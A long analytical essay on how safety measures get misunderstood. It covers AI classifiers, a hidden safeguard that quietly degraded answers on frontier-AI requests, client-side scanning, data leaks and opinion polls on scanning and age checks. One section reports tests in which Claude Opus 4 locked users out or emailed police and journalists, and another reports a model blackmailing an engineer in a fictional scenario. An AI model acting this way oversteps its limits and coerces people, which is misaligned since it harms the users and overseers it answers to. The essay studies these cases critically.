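Anthropic also uses the term "false positive" in two ways. The report on its next model, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic's August announcement also counts a margin of requests that the company blocks on purpose, though it considers them probably harmless. When a user's innocent question falls within that margin, the filter has worked correctly under the report's definition but produced a false positive under the announcement's. The Fable 5.1 report says that the new model produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but this comparison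 leaves out July's stricter security classifier.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice when it applied to requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively, instead of switching to Opus. The rest of the passage, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentions methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

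Anthropic had therefore disclosed the safeguard, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. It left the safeguard out of the launch announcement, which listed the three other classifiers and said that users would be informed whenever those caused a switch. Because of what Anthropic chose to announce, anyone who read only the announcement would have wrongly concluded that Fable 5 never held back in secret.

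Once people found the paragraph, most of the prominent critics described it correctly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the hidden filter. He called the visible ones frustrating but accepted that Anthropic had every right to use them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected other reactions. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Howard's objection is informed disagreement, and Ball was describing a reason for distrust. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, joked that the model would become "a bit dumb" about the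 AI side of Alzheimer's research. That overstated the safeguard's scope, unless he meant it as a prediction, which his other posts suggest he partly did.

The safeguard could do harm even though it affected only a small share of traffic. If 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% are poor on purpose, only about one poor answer in 170 is deliberate, but users can't tell which kind they got. AI researchers have more reason than most to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, because the deliberate ones are concentrated among a few organizations. Developers had also complained earlier in the year that Anthropic quietly made changes that worsened Claude Code.

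Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy a day after the launch, making these flagged requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8, as other flagged requests did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. Anthropic gave up that advantage by making the safeguard visible, and warned that users might now see more false positives.

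The protest very probably caused this change, since little else happened in the day between the launch and the reversal. But Anthropic ended only the secrecy and still blocks a narrow set of frontier AI tasks. Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category.

### Identity checks for fuller access

Developers can also relax the filters for people they have vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program reduces classifier refusals for approved security professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access since October 2026. Applicants verify their identity and describe their security work, and the highest level involves a review with the US government.

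Vetting users lowers the base rate of harmful requests. Suppose only one request in 100,000 from vetted users is harmful, instead of one in 1,000. At a threshold of 2, the classifier in the earlier example would block about 22,700 harmless requests per million to stop eight harmful ones. A looser threshold makes more sense for this group, while the threshold for everyone else can stay the same. Anthropic uses a milder version of this idea in Opus 5, where "account trust signals" help reduce false positives.

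This moves some of the burden from the classifier to the application process. Anthropic requires data retention by default, with some exemptions, and can narrow or withdraw access later. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level. An organization may fail to qualify because of the legal environment it works in, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The error rate that matters to legitimate applicants is how often Anthropic turns them away, and its page gives no figure for this.

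People without special access can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose whether to rephrase it or send it to another model. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. It says these classifiers have its lowest false positive rates, but the support page doesn't give the rates, so a customer billed for a harmless question can't tell how unusual that is.

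## Interviews and media studies: how technical misconceptions form and spread

When Claude's filters blocked users, they had to guess why, and many imagined a list of forbidden words. Researchers call a person's idea of how a system works a *mental model*. Wrong mental models of safety measures often form when an announcement leaves something out and people fill the gap with what they know about a more familiar system. Reporters and social media users then repeat the guess without its qualifications, and by the time the operator denies it, the denial sounds evasive.

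### What announcements leave out

*Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) covers 352 press releases and safety posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. The companies often didn't make clear where a feature was available, what triggered it or whether it worked. In 2021 TikTok wrote that accounts would be private by default for users aged 13 to 15. It later wrote that this applied to everyone under 18, without mentioning the change. YouTube promised that a new classifier would remove twice as many predatory comments, but didn't say how many it was already removing.

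A parent who remembered TikTok's first announcement would now hold a false belief through no fault of their own. But Ma and colleagues studied only what the companies wrote, not how many readers misunderstood it. They also acknowledge a good reason for some of the vagueness: a detailed description of a safeguard can help people evade it.

### Folk theories

People who use a system every day have to act without a complete explanation of it. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, argues that opaque platforms force users to speculate about how they work, and to revise their ideas whenever the platform changes. Researchers call these ideas *folk theories*, meaning informal explanations of what a system does and what its effects will be. A folk theory can guide what someone does even if it is vague or wrong.

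In February 2016, BuzzFeed News incorrectly reported that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz's *Algorithms ruin everything* examined users' folk theories in 102,827 English-language tweets from the following five days, excluding retweets. The researchers and their assistants classified about 10,000 tweets by hand and used those to train software that classified the rest.

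Most of the protesters' theories were too vague to be wrong about the technology. Users typically wrote about "the algorithm" as an outside force that would change Twitter, and only some described how it might work. They resisted the change mainly because it would break a particular expectation, such as seeing posts as they happened. Users with more detailed theories tended to have more specific complaints.

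The protesters believed the report, so they were mistaken about Twitter's plans. But many would presumably have objected just as much if it had been true. A denial could have ended the protest without changing anyone's mind about ranked feeds. *#RIPINSTAGRAM*, a similar study of protests against Instagram's ranked feed, also found principled objections. Users complained that the company was violating their autonomy, serving commercial interests and favoring the mainstream.

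### What experts think on-device scanning is

Mental models also differ among people who work on a subject. For *Mental Models, Expectations and Implications of Client-Side Scanning* (2024), Bhardwaj, Guthoff and colleagues interviewed 28 experts in 25 sessions between November 2022 and June 2023. The participants came from fields such as child protection, law enforcement, digital rights, politics, technology companies and academia. The interviewer asked them to explain on-device scanning as they would to a friend with no technical background, then to draw the full process. To keep the technology separate from its best-known purpose, the interviewer did not mention child abuse during these tasks.

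The experts described many different systems. Some meant software that compares files with a list of known material, while others meant machine learning that judges new material. Most mentioned images, video, audio or text, but one included the user's behavior and said "you can literally scan for every single bit on the user phone". The scanner could be in one app, in the operating system or deeper in the device. It might run only when someone sent or uploaded a file, or at any time, and users might or might not be able to decline it. These options already allow 24 combinations, and people use the same name for all of them.

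Two experts can therefore disagree about "client-side scanning" even when each is right about the system they have in mind. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that people may dismiss valid arguments for this reason. An early version of the interviews asked about scanning for child abuse, copyright violations, a government's chosen targets and advertising. The researchers kept only child abuse because the other examples had influenced what participants thought a scanner could look for.

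Several experts used analogies to explain scanning to a layperson. Some compared it to a person who opens a letter just after someone has written it, and others to a wiretap or a snitch. One compared it to a speed camera, which watches every car but reacts only to speeding ones.

Each comparison is partly accurate and partly misleading. The opened letter suggests that a person reads everything, but Apple's reviewers would have seen nothing from an account below the threshold of 30 matches. The speed camera is closer to Apple's design in that respect, but drivers can find out the speed limit, whereas iPhone owners could not have read the list of banned images. Someone who has only heard the comparison can't tell which parts are misleading.

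Participants with more technical knowledge found it easier to separate scanning from the fight against child abuse, and often called scanning a terrible solution. Those with less knowledge tended to see it as a possible solution, though they admitted they might not know enough to judge. An operator that blamed the opposition on ignorance would expect the reverse. But the study can't show that knowledge made people more critical. The researchers chose participants for their roles and partly through personal recommendations, and a security researcher may differ from a child protection worker in values as well as knowledge.

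The analysis also involved a lot of judgment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two researchers scored 0.64 when they independently coded two interviews for mental models, and only 0.34 for expectations and implications. They discussed their differences afterwards. The study is good evidence that the experts' models varied, but not of how common each model is.

### Apple's scanner in an academic paper

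Specialists can also pass on factual errors. Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues presented a survey paper, *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use*, at a leading security conference in 2023. It states that Apple's system would calculate "cryptographic hashes of all images saved on the device". Apple planned to hash only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, and to use perceptual rather than cryptographic hashes.

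A reader who believed the whole phrase would have worried too much about how many photos Apple would check and too little about mistaken matches. "All images" makes the scanner sound more intrusive than it was. "Cryptographic" makes it sound more precise than it was. Changing a single pixel gives a picture a completely different cryptographic hash, and two different pictures practically never share one by accident, but they sometimes share a perceptual hash.

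Geierhaas and colleagues cite *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson et al., 2021), which correctly explains that Apple's scanner would work only when iCloud Photos was on. *Bugs in our Pockets* also suggests that Apple "may have confused the public debate" by announcing three measures at once: the photo scanner, a Messages feature, and a change to how Siri handled searches for abuse material. The Messages feature would have checked pictures that never went to iCloud, so anyone who confused it with the photo scanner could easily have concluded that Apple would scan everything.

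The error does not undermine the survey's results, because the questions described scanning in general rather than Apple's design. That may be partly why nobody caught it. Bhardwaj and colleagues also wrote that Apple planned to scan "images stored on-device". Those photos were stored on the device, but the phrase leaves out that Apple would have scanned them only if their owner was uploading them. A later author relying on that summary could easily turn it into "all images".

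### The leaked Discord IDs

The technology site Make Tech Easier reported that hackers had stolen around 70,000 IDs from Persona, the company whose age checks Discord had tested in Britain. In October 2025, Discord had named a different company, the customer service contractor 5CA, and said the breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's Customer Support or Trust and Safety teams.

The article also says that Discord had used Persona for customer support and no longer did, so the writer seems to have confused two companies from Discord's apology of February 2026. In that post, Discord mentioned the breach at "our third-party customer service provider" without naming 5CA, and said it no longer worked with that provider. A few paragraphs later, it named Persona as a company it had tested and rejected. A reader who knew that an outside company had lost the IDs, and saw that Discord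 had just dropped Persona, could easily have thought Persona was the company that lost them.

News coverage also put the two stories together. A Fortune (2026) article about the dispute over Persona described the 5CA breach as an earlier case of a vendor accused of mishandling Discord users' information. The article correctly identified 5CA, but a hurried reader might have remembered only Persona and the stolen IDs.

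The mistake affected the writer's conclusion. The writer says they would never have uploaded an ID to "a company that had just been hacked", which is a sensible rule, but they applied it to the wrong company. The writer also makes an error in Discord's favor, reporting that 90% of users never try to open age-restricted content, when Discord's figure also included some who do.

### Claude Opus 4 and the feature nobody designed

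In May 2025 many people came to believe that Anthropic had built a feature into its new model, Claude Opus 4, that would report users to the police. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic had described how the model behaved in tests. When testers put it in a scenario where its user was doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it something like "take initiative", it often took drastic action, such as locking the user out of a system or emailing the police and journalists.

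VentureBeat preserved several stages of the story, and the conditions disappear from one version to the next before returning:

| Version | What the user has done | What the model has been given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | "Egregious wrongdoing" | A command line and a prompt such as "take initiative" |
| First post by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher | Something "egregiously immoral" | Command-line tools, with no mention of the prompt |
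| A startup founder's reply | "Something illegal" | Nothing mentioned |
| Bowman's revised post | Something "egregiously evil" | Unlimited tools and an unusual prompt |

So a post by one of Anthropic's own researchers left out the first important condition. The founder then left out the others and wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer. VentureBeat itself called the behavior a "feature" and later clarified in a correction that Anthropic had not intentionally designed it. But the corrected article still contains the phrase "Anthropic's stated policy and feature" further down.

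A similar thing happened to another test in the same system card. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, said in the first line of the summary that the model had turned to blackmail in a fictional test. The headline did not mention that the test was fictional, so someone who read nothing else would probably have thought that the model had threatened a real engineer.

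In both cases the shorter version was also more alarming, because it left out the conditions that made the behavior unlikely to affect an ordinary user. Those conditions took up most of the longer version.

### Why denials sound evasive

Bowman withdrew his first post because people were taking it out of context. He wrote that the behavior was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat reports that critics remained unconvinced, and they had some reason to doubt him. In its system card, Anthropic advised users to be careful with prompts that encourage bold action, which would be odd advice if the behavior could occur only in a laboratory. Bowman had also called the style of prompt "unusual but not super exotic" in his revised post. He was right that Anthropic had not built a reporting feature, but his claim about normal usage went further than the system card did.

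Discord and 5CA, its customer service provider, may both have been truthful about the Discord breach, but each told users whose IDs had leaked that the failure was not in its own systems. Discord stated that this was "not a breach of Discord" but of 5CA. According to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025), 5CA replied that its systems had not been compromised and that the cause might be human error. The attackers claimed to have used a support agent's account. If so, both denials may have been true, since someone can misuse a valid login without breaking into anything.

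By February, Discord had admitted that asking people to take its word "isn't realistic". In both cases, a correct denial answered a narrower question than the one people were worried about. Users wanted to know whether Claude might act against them or whether their documents were safe, but they were told what "feature" meant or which contractor was responsible. These examples don't show that denials make matters worse, because VentureBeat quoted people who were still angry, and anyone Bowman had reassured had less reason to post about it.

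### The social amplification of risk

Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework in 1988 to explain why the public reaction to a hazard can be much larger or smaller than experts expect. In the framework, news of an event is a signal that passes through "stations", such as journalists, campaigners, government agencies and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes it on, which can strengthen or weaken the signal. The reaction can then have "ripple effects" far from the original event, such as lost sales, new laws or distrust of a whole industry.

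Public attention to WhatsApp's privacy changes has not matched their apparent scope. Be Connected's *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021), an Australian government page, recounts that hardly anyone noticed in 2016 when WhatsApp told users it would share their data with its parent company, Facebook. In January 2021, WhatsApp announced an update that sounded much narrower, about messages to businesses and the sharing of that information with Facebook. The announcement caused so much confusion and bad press that WhatsApp postponed the change from February to May to explain it.

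The framework fits this history, but it would also have fitted the opposite one. If users had protested in 2016 and ignored the update in 2021, one could still say that the stations had amplified the first signal and weakened the second. The framework is a useful list of things to look for, but it does not predict which announcement will cause an uproar.

Saying that people amplified a risk also requires knowing how large the risk was to begin with. That is possible in principle for a scanner's error rate, but much harder for the risk that a government will later demand a different list, because there is no agreed probability for that. If the operator's estimate becomes the starting point, everyone who worries more than the operator will appear to be exaggerating. The picture of a signal passing through stations also leaves little room for critics who investigate the risk themselves and add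 new information. *Bugs in our Pockets* reports that, after Apple's announcement, researchers recovered an early version of the company's hashing software and published tools for making pictures that the software would treat as matches.

### Measuring the spread

Li, Sihag and colleagues (2022), in *Narratives*, used software to find 129,075 posts about privacy among 4.5 million on Reddit. The monthly number peaked at more than four times the median in January 2021, the month of WhatsApp's announcement, though part of the rise came from Reddit's growth. New privacy laws had only a brief effect on the discussion. Li and colleagues argue that stories people can easily retell, such as the contest between WhatsApp and Telegram, had more influence. They did not check whether the posts were true, which is harder than counting them.

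A surge in discussion can also have little practical effect. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* reports that about 26% of the WhatsApp users in one study wanted to switch because of the update, but only 0.5% uninstalled the app.

Singhal, Kumarswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Misinformation Detection on Social Media*, tried to measure false claims directly. They collected posts from June 2019 to November 2020 about the security and privacy of the video-calling service Zoom and trained software to recognize misinformation. The software flagged 18% of the relevant posts on Facebook, 4% on Reddit, and 3% each on Instagram and Twitter. Because Twitter had far more posts on the subject, its 3% amounted to about 15,000 posts, compared with about 2,000 on Facebook. The flagged Twitter posts came from about 11,600 accounts, so a few users can't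 have written most of them.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. The researchers had only 109 examples of misinformation among the 13,200 posts they labeled by hand. They later checked 200 of the software's decisions on Twitter, apparently 100 posts it had flagged and 100 it had not, and found about 90% correct. If the mistakes were evenly divided, ten of the 100 unflagged posts were really misinformation. Because unflagged posts were 97% of the total, the true share would then be about:

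0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 12%

That is four times the published figure. If all the mistakes were among the flagged posts instead, the true share would be only 2.4%.

The definition causes a further problem because it covers posts that gave no evidence and that the researchers could not verify, as well as posts that contradicted trusted sources. In one of their published examples, Singhal and colleagues marked as false a tweet from April 24, 2020, which complained, among other things, that Zoom calls had no end-to-end encryption. Zoom did encrypt its calls at the time, but it did not introduce end-to-end encryption for meetings until October 2020, so the tweet was right on that point. Any study that counts false beliefs about a technical measure needs to establish what was technically true when each statement was made.

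### Wrong in detail and right about the risk

A critic who has made a technical mistake can reply that it doesn't matter, because the danger is real anyway. Apple's case provides some good evidence for this reply. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) notes that much of the early criticism about surveillance was hypothetical, then tests how far an attacker could use such a scanner to watch people's physical surroundings. Its experiments found that a scanner that detects illegal images more robustly is also more useful for covert surveillance. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) cites other research showing that someone could hide a second purpose, such as facial recognition, inside the scanning software.

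Even with these findings, the claim that Apple planned to search every photo on the phone is false. Correcting it would not answer someone who was mainly worried about what the scanner might search for later. But the correction matters to someone who wants to avoid the scan, because turning off iCloud Photos would have been enough.

The same distinction applies to the other two errors. Naming Persona instead of 5CA is unfair to Persona and matters to anyone choosing between vendors, but it does not weaken the general argument that companies lose the documents people send them. The belief that Anthropic built a reporting feature is wrong, but a company that gives Claude broad access to its systems and tells it to act boldly has reason to worry about what the model might do, unlike someone who only asks Claude for recipes.

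The reply is weakest when it could excuse any mistake. Singhal and colleagues quote a tweet that called Zoom a "Chinese spying tool" and said it used no encryption. The person who posted it could say that the general worry about Zoom's privacy was justified, and some of it was. But Zoom's other faults don't make the claims about spying and encryption more credible. A critic can be right about a risk only if they said something specific enough for later evidence to support or count against.

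## Surveys and usage data: what people say they accept and what they do

Protest posts and open letters come from people who feel strongly enough to write or sign them. Surveys also reach people with no complaint, and most surveys have found much more support for scanning and age checks than the protests suggest. But support depends heavily on what the question mentions, and many people who approve of a measure would rather not go through it themselves.

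### What Germans would accept

Geierhaas and colleagues, whose paper misdescribed Apple's scanner, surveyed 1,062 people who roughly matched the German population in age, gender and state. The survey covered software, preinstalled by the manufacturer, that automatically searches for signs of crime. Each participant saw six of eight scenarios, which varied in whether the software searched a device or cloud storage, whether it looked at pictures or text messages, and whether a law enforcement agency or a company such as Apple investigated anything suspicious. For each scenario, participants said whether they would approve of using the software to fight each of five crimes.

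Approval depended most on which crime the scanning targeted. On average, 65% approved of scanning for child abuse, 61% for terrorism and 51% for drug trafficking, but only 38% for tax evasion and 33% for drug use.

The researchers measured the other effects as odds ratios. The odds of approval are the chance that someone approves divided by the chance that they don't. Having the police investigate instead of a company multiplied the odds by 1.87, which would raise a 50% chance of approval to about 65%. Scanning the device instead of the cloud multiplied them by 1.06, which would raise 50% to only 51.5%, a statistically detectable but negligible difference in favor of the device. Yet one of the specialists' main objections to Apple's plan was that it searched people's own devices. The participants may not have understood the difference, since the scenarios did not mention, for example, that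 people can avoid a cloud scan by turning off cloud storage.

The survey also included an experiment on persuasion. Before the scenarios, about a third of the participants read that critics consider such software mass surveillance, that the list of crimes could easily grow, and that errors could get innocent people interrogated or their accounts blocked. Another third read arguments in favor, and the rest read only a neutral description. People who had read the criticism approved in 48% of their answers, compared with 50% for those who had read the favorable arguments and 51% for those who had read neither. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the survey with milder texts had found no effect either.

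With about 350 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few percentage points. A few sentences in a questionnaire also have much less influence than weeks of news coverage. Still, the text covered three of the critics' main arguments and did not turn participants against scanning.

One reason may be that many supporters already had doubts. Of the 848 people who approved of at least one use, 55% were worried about misuse, 27% were undecided and 18% were unworried. Many people therefore accept scanning even though they fear later uses.

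The researchers asked participants who disapproved of any use to explain why, and 706 did. Their answers might have helped separate false beliefs from informed disagreement, but the paper does not analyze them.

### Does technical knowledge make people more favorable?

In the German survey, people with more computer skills supported scanning slightly less. If ignorance were the main cause of opposition, as the deficit model implies, they should have supported it more. The correlation between computer skills and approval of scanning was −0.088, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Computer skills accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in approval (the square of the correlation).

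| Compared with approval of scanning | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Having computer skills | −0.088 | 0.8% |
| Trust in the government | 0.155 | 2% |
| Trust in law enforcement agencies | 0.185 | 3% |
| Trust in companies | 0.262 | 7% |
| Side taken in the debate on surveillance and privacy | 0.448 | 20% |

Trust was a better predictor than skill, though still a weak one. Geierhaas and colleagues cite contact-tracing research with similar findings about trust, including Häring and colleagues' study of Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19.

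The result counts against a simple deficit model, but the test was rough. The question covered only skills such as programming or system administration, and a programmer may know nothing about how a scanner matches photos. A better test would quiz participants on the scanner itself and compare their scores with their opinions.

Opponents of scanning sometimes assume a deficit model too, in which the public supports scanning because it doesn't understand the consequences. One of the four German researchers wrote that before the study he had assumed most people would not want mass surveillance technology if they understood it and thought about its consequences. The experiment gives that view little support either, since describing some of the consequences barely changed people's answers.

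### How a measure can fail despite majority support

In this survey, about two-thirds of Germans said they would accept scanning for child abuse. Yet Apple abandoned its scanner, and EU governments gave up on compulsory scanning. The failure of the seat-belt interlock is easier to explain, because most drivers disliked it.

This is probably partly because opponents cared more. In the German survey, 114 people (11%) disapproved of every use in every scenario they saw, and 80 (8%) approved of every use. The researchers considered whether the 114 had just clicked through the survey, but 89 of them gave sensible reasons for their answers.

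A company can lose more from committed opponents than it can gain from people who merely approve. Suppose a phone maker has 100 million customers, of whom 65 million approve of a scanner and 11 million oppose it whatever its purpose. If one in 20 of the committed opponents switches to a rival, the company loses 550,000 customers. It gains almost none, because hardly anyone buys a phone to have their own pictures scanned. The survey had no question about switching, so the one-in-20 rate is invented, but the imbalance does not depend on the exact number.

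The majority's approval also depended on what the scanner looked for. Most participants did not approve of scanning for tax evasion or drug use, and Apple's critics predicted that governments would demand scanning for things beyond what Apple had proposed. Someone could therefore accept the scanner Apple described and reject the one its critics expected. The critics may also have needed to convince only Apple, which later adopted much of their argument.

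If a small group decides what happens to a measure, false beliefs in the rest of the population may not affect the outcome. A survey of the whole population can't show whether misunderstanding ended a measure unless it identifies the people who took action and records what they believed.

### How the question changes the answer

In European polls, support for scanning messages has ranged from 18% to 87%. The lowest figure comes from a YouGov poll of 10,265 people in ten EU countries in spring 2021, announced in Patrick Breyer's *Poll*. Breyer, who commissioned it, was then a member of the European Parliament and opposed scanning.

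The highest figure comes from the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer 532 Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023), an online survey of 26,270 adults. The Commission's home affairs department requested the survey while the Commission was trying to get its scanning law passed. Two child protection organizations, ECPAT International and NSPCC, sponsored a third poll, the *ECPAT x NSPCC Online Safety Poll* (2023), which covered 25,151 adults in 15 EU countries and the UK.

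| Commissioned or conducted by | What people judged | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Breyer | Automatic searches of everyone's personal email and messages for suspected abuse material | 18% |
| Geierhaas and colleagues | Preinstalled software that searches pictures or text messages to fight child abuse | 65% |
| ECPAT International and NSPCC | Rules requiring services to detect, remove and report abuse material or grooming in end-to-end encrypted messages | 73% |
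| European Commission | Detection of abuse material and grooming in end-to-end encrypted messages, on platforms where the risk is significant | 83% |
| European Commission | The same detection in messages such as email and chat, with no mention of encryption | 87% |

Breyer's question emphasized whose messages the software would search, while the Commission's emphasized what the software would find. Both descriptions can be accurate, because software has to check innocent messages to find the illegal ones. But the Commission asked only about platforms with a significant risk of abuse, so the two polls asked about slightly different things.

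Patrick Breyer objected in *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control* that the wording of the Commission's 2023 poll implied software that finds only abuse and never makes mistakes. The questions did say that the tools might interfere with privacy, but those he criticized did not mention false positives. Breyer also quoted Höpner and Jurczyk's charge that the Eurobarometer "blurs the line between research and propaganda". Their paper, *How the eurobarometer blurs the Line between research and propaganda*, covered surveys from 1995 to 2010. When asked about the 2023 poll, Höpner criticized that too, saying it contained only "sunshine questions", which invite answers that suit the Commission.

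Höpner gave as one example a statement that exchanges of child abuse material should be left undetected, and asked who would agree with it. Sixteen percent of respondents did, while 94% agreed that such exchanges should be detected and investigated. Because those figures add up to 110%, about one person in ten must have agreed with both statements. Some of them probably misread the statement or answered carelessly, which is a reason not to put much weight on differences of a few points.

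Two consecutive questions in the Commission's poll show how much the choice of answers matters. The first asked whether services should detect abuse voluntarily or be legally obliged to in some circumstances. About 57% chose a legal obligation and 38% chose voluntary action, though in France 60% preferred voluntary action. The next question offered no alternative to the proposed law and warned that detecting abuse in online exchanges would become illegal if the EU did not agree on the law by August 2024. In response, 78% were in favor of the law. But the EU could also extend the temporary exemption for voluntary scanning, which it later did.

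### Wanting both encryption and scanning

Mentioning encryption hardly lowered support for scanning. In the poll for ECPAT International and the NSPCC, 76% wanted compulsory detection in direct messages and 73% wanted it in end-to-end encrypted ones. In the Commission's poll, support for detection was 87% and 83%, respectively.

Yet most Europeans also want encryption. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, surveyed 26,453 randomly selected people in November 2025, and 77% said it was important that encryption protected their private messages. If this survey and the Commission's both represent the public well, and opinion did not change much between them, at least 60% of Europeans both want encryption and support scanning encrypted messages, because 83% and 77% add up to 60 percentage points more than 100%.

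Some of these people may not have realized that the two can conflict. The Commission defined end-to-end encryption in its question but did not mention that detection would have to happen on someone's device.

Others may want encryption mainly as protection from criminals. In the FRA survey, 62% of respondents were concerned about criminals getting into their private messages without permission, but only 37% were concerned about law enforcement doing it. Someone who worries about hackers but not the police can want encryption and accept a scanner without contradiction, unless they think the scanner would help hackers.

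This might explain why another survey found that arguments did change people's answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which argues against weakening encryption, reports that support for scanning fell in four Nordic countries when the questions stated that it would weaken security. The German text had mentioned the risks of surveillance and errors but not of hackers. But the Center gives no percentages in its article, and it assumes that scanning must weaken encryption, which supporters of on-device scanning would dispute.

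Teenagers' answers also depend on the question. *Poll* (2023), from the digital rights network EDRi, reported that 80% of 13- to 17-year-olds in 13 EU countries would not feel comfortable being politically active or exploring their sexuality if the authorities could monitor their communication to look for abuse. The concern is serious, but the question assumed monitoring by the authorities, whereas the proposed law would have had companies scan communication and report what they found.

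### Support for age checks and willingness to take them

In July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act began to require age checks on pornography sites and on some other services with harmful material. According to YouGov, 80% of Britons supported such rules just before they took effect, 69% just after and 75% about eight months later. The drop may be partly due to a change in wording. YouGov's *How have Britons reacted to age verification* notes that the earlier question was about "pornography websites" and the later one about sites that "may contain pornographic material", which could include an ordinary social network.

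Far fewer people expected the rules to work than supported them. The share who thought the rules would effectively keep minors away from pornography fell from 34% to 24% in the week they took effect, and was 31% in the 2026 poll. Among supporters, who were 75% of the public, it was only 38%. Supporters who expected the checks to work were therefore about 28.5% of all Britons, which leaves only about 2.5% who expected them to work but did not support them.

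The doubters were not necessarily misinformed, because no age check can keep out every minor without blocking many adults. People may also reasonably support a rule that stops only some children.

Support dropped much further when pollsters asked people about their own behavior. In Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness*, 69% supported the checks, but only 19% would prove their age to use a dating app and 14% to visit a pornography site. In the same survey, Ipsos asked more generally how likely people were to submit proof of age to use a platform or website. Ipsos' *Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that 48% of all respondents said they were likely to and 30% unlikely. The share who said they were likely to was 60% among parents with a child at home and 37% among people who had voted for the right-wing party Reform UK.

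The 14% figure is a share of all respondents, including people who never visit pornography sites and so have no reason to prove their age. It does not mean that 86% of visitors would refuse a check. If a quarter of adults visited these sites, and everyone willing to take the check were among them, 14% of all adults would be 56% of visitors. Some people may also be embarrassed to tell a pollster that they would use such a site.

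*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in other countries. In the United States, 71% of adults wanted social media services to verify users' ages, but about two-thirds were not comfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company. Lueks and colleagues conclude that many adults support the rules for other people but dislike the intrusion when it affects them. Similarly, in OpenAI's surveys, the public liked the idea of detecting AI text, but ChatGPT's users feared the consequences.

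But many of these people may object only to how their age is checked. In one Australian survey, fewer than 5% of adults fully trusted platforms to store their information securely, and almost half did not trust them at all. Someone with little trust in platforms can support age checks and still refuse to send a platform their passport. Australians were most comfortable with a token that confirms a person's age without revealing anything else, which would meet that objection.

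Supporters of a ban may also not have thought about how it would be enforced. In Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s*, support for a British ban fell to about half if everyone had to upload an ID or credit card. Who holds that data matters a great deal to specialists, but support was almost the same whether it would be the platforms (50%) or companies such as Apple and Google (51%). The public's answers also barely changed between scanning on the device and scanning in the cloud, another choice that matters to specialists.

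### What Britons did after July 2025

Usage data can show whether people do what they told pollsters, but the British figures are hard to interpret. Brown (2025), in *VPN ban for all under-18s has support from majority of Brits*, reports that Pornhub lost 38% of its daily UK visitors, more than a million people, but does not explain how the figure was measured. The missing visitors may include minors, whom the law was meant to keep out, and adults who gave up pornography, went to another site or used a VPN.

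The 62% of visits that remained do not necessarily contradict the survey in which only 14% of Britons said they would prove their age to a pornography site. The 62% is a share of earlier visitors, while the 14% is a share of the whole public. The traffic figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining visitors had completed an age check.

In a January 2026 poll of 1,397 people in the UK who use pornography, 45% had visited sites that did not comply with age-verification rules. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, reports the poll in *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn*. This suggests that the checks were easy to avoid, but some of these people may have used the same sites before the law took effect, or may not have known that the sites were breaking it.

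The number of VPN downloads would not show how many people avoided the checks. One person may try several VPNs, people also install them for work or to watch foreign television, and a download does not show whether the user is a child or an adult. A count of completed checks can include the same adult several times, on different sites, and it leaves out people who see the request and leave.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, says in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* that services are deploying age checks on an unprecedented scale. This is evidence that the law changed what companies do, but not that users accept the checks, because a site can introduce a check that most of its visitors avoid.

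Even perfect traffic data would not show why people avoid a check. Someone who uses a VPN because they misunderstand the check and someone who uses one because they object to it on principle would both appear as visitors from abroad.

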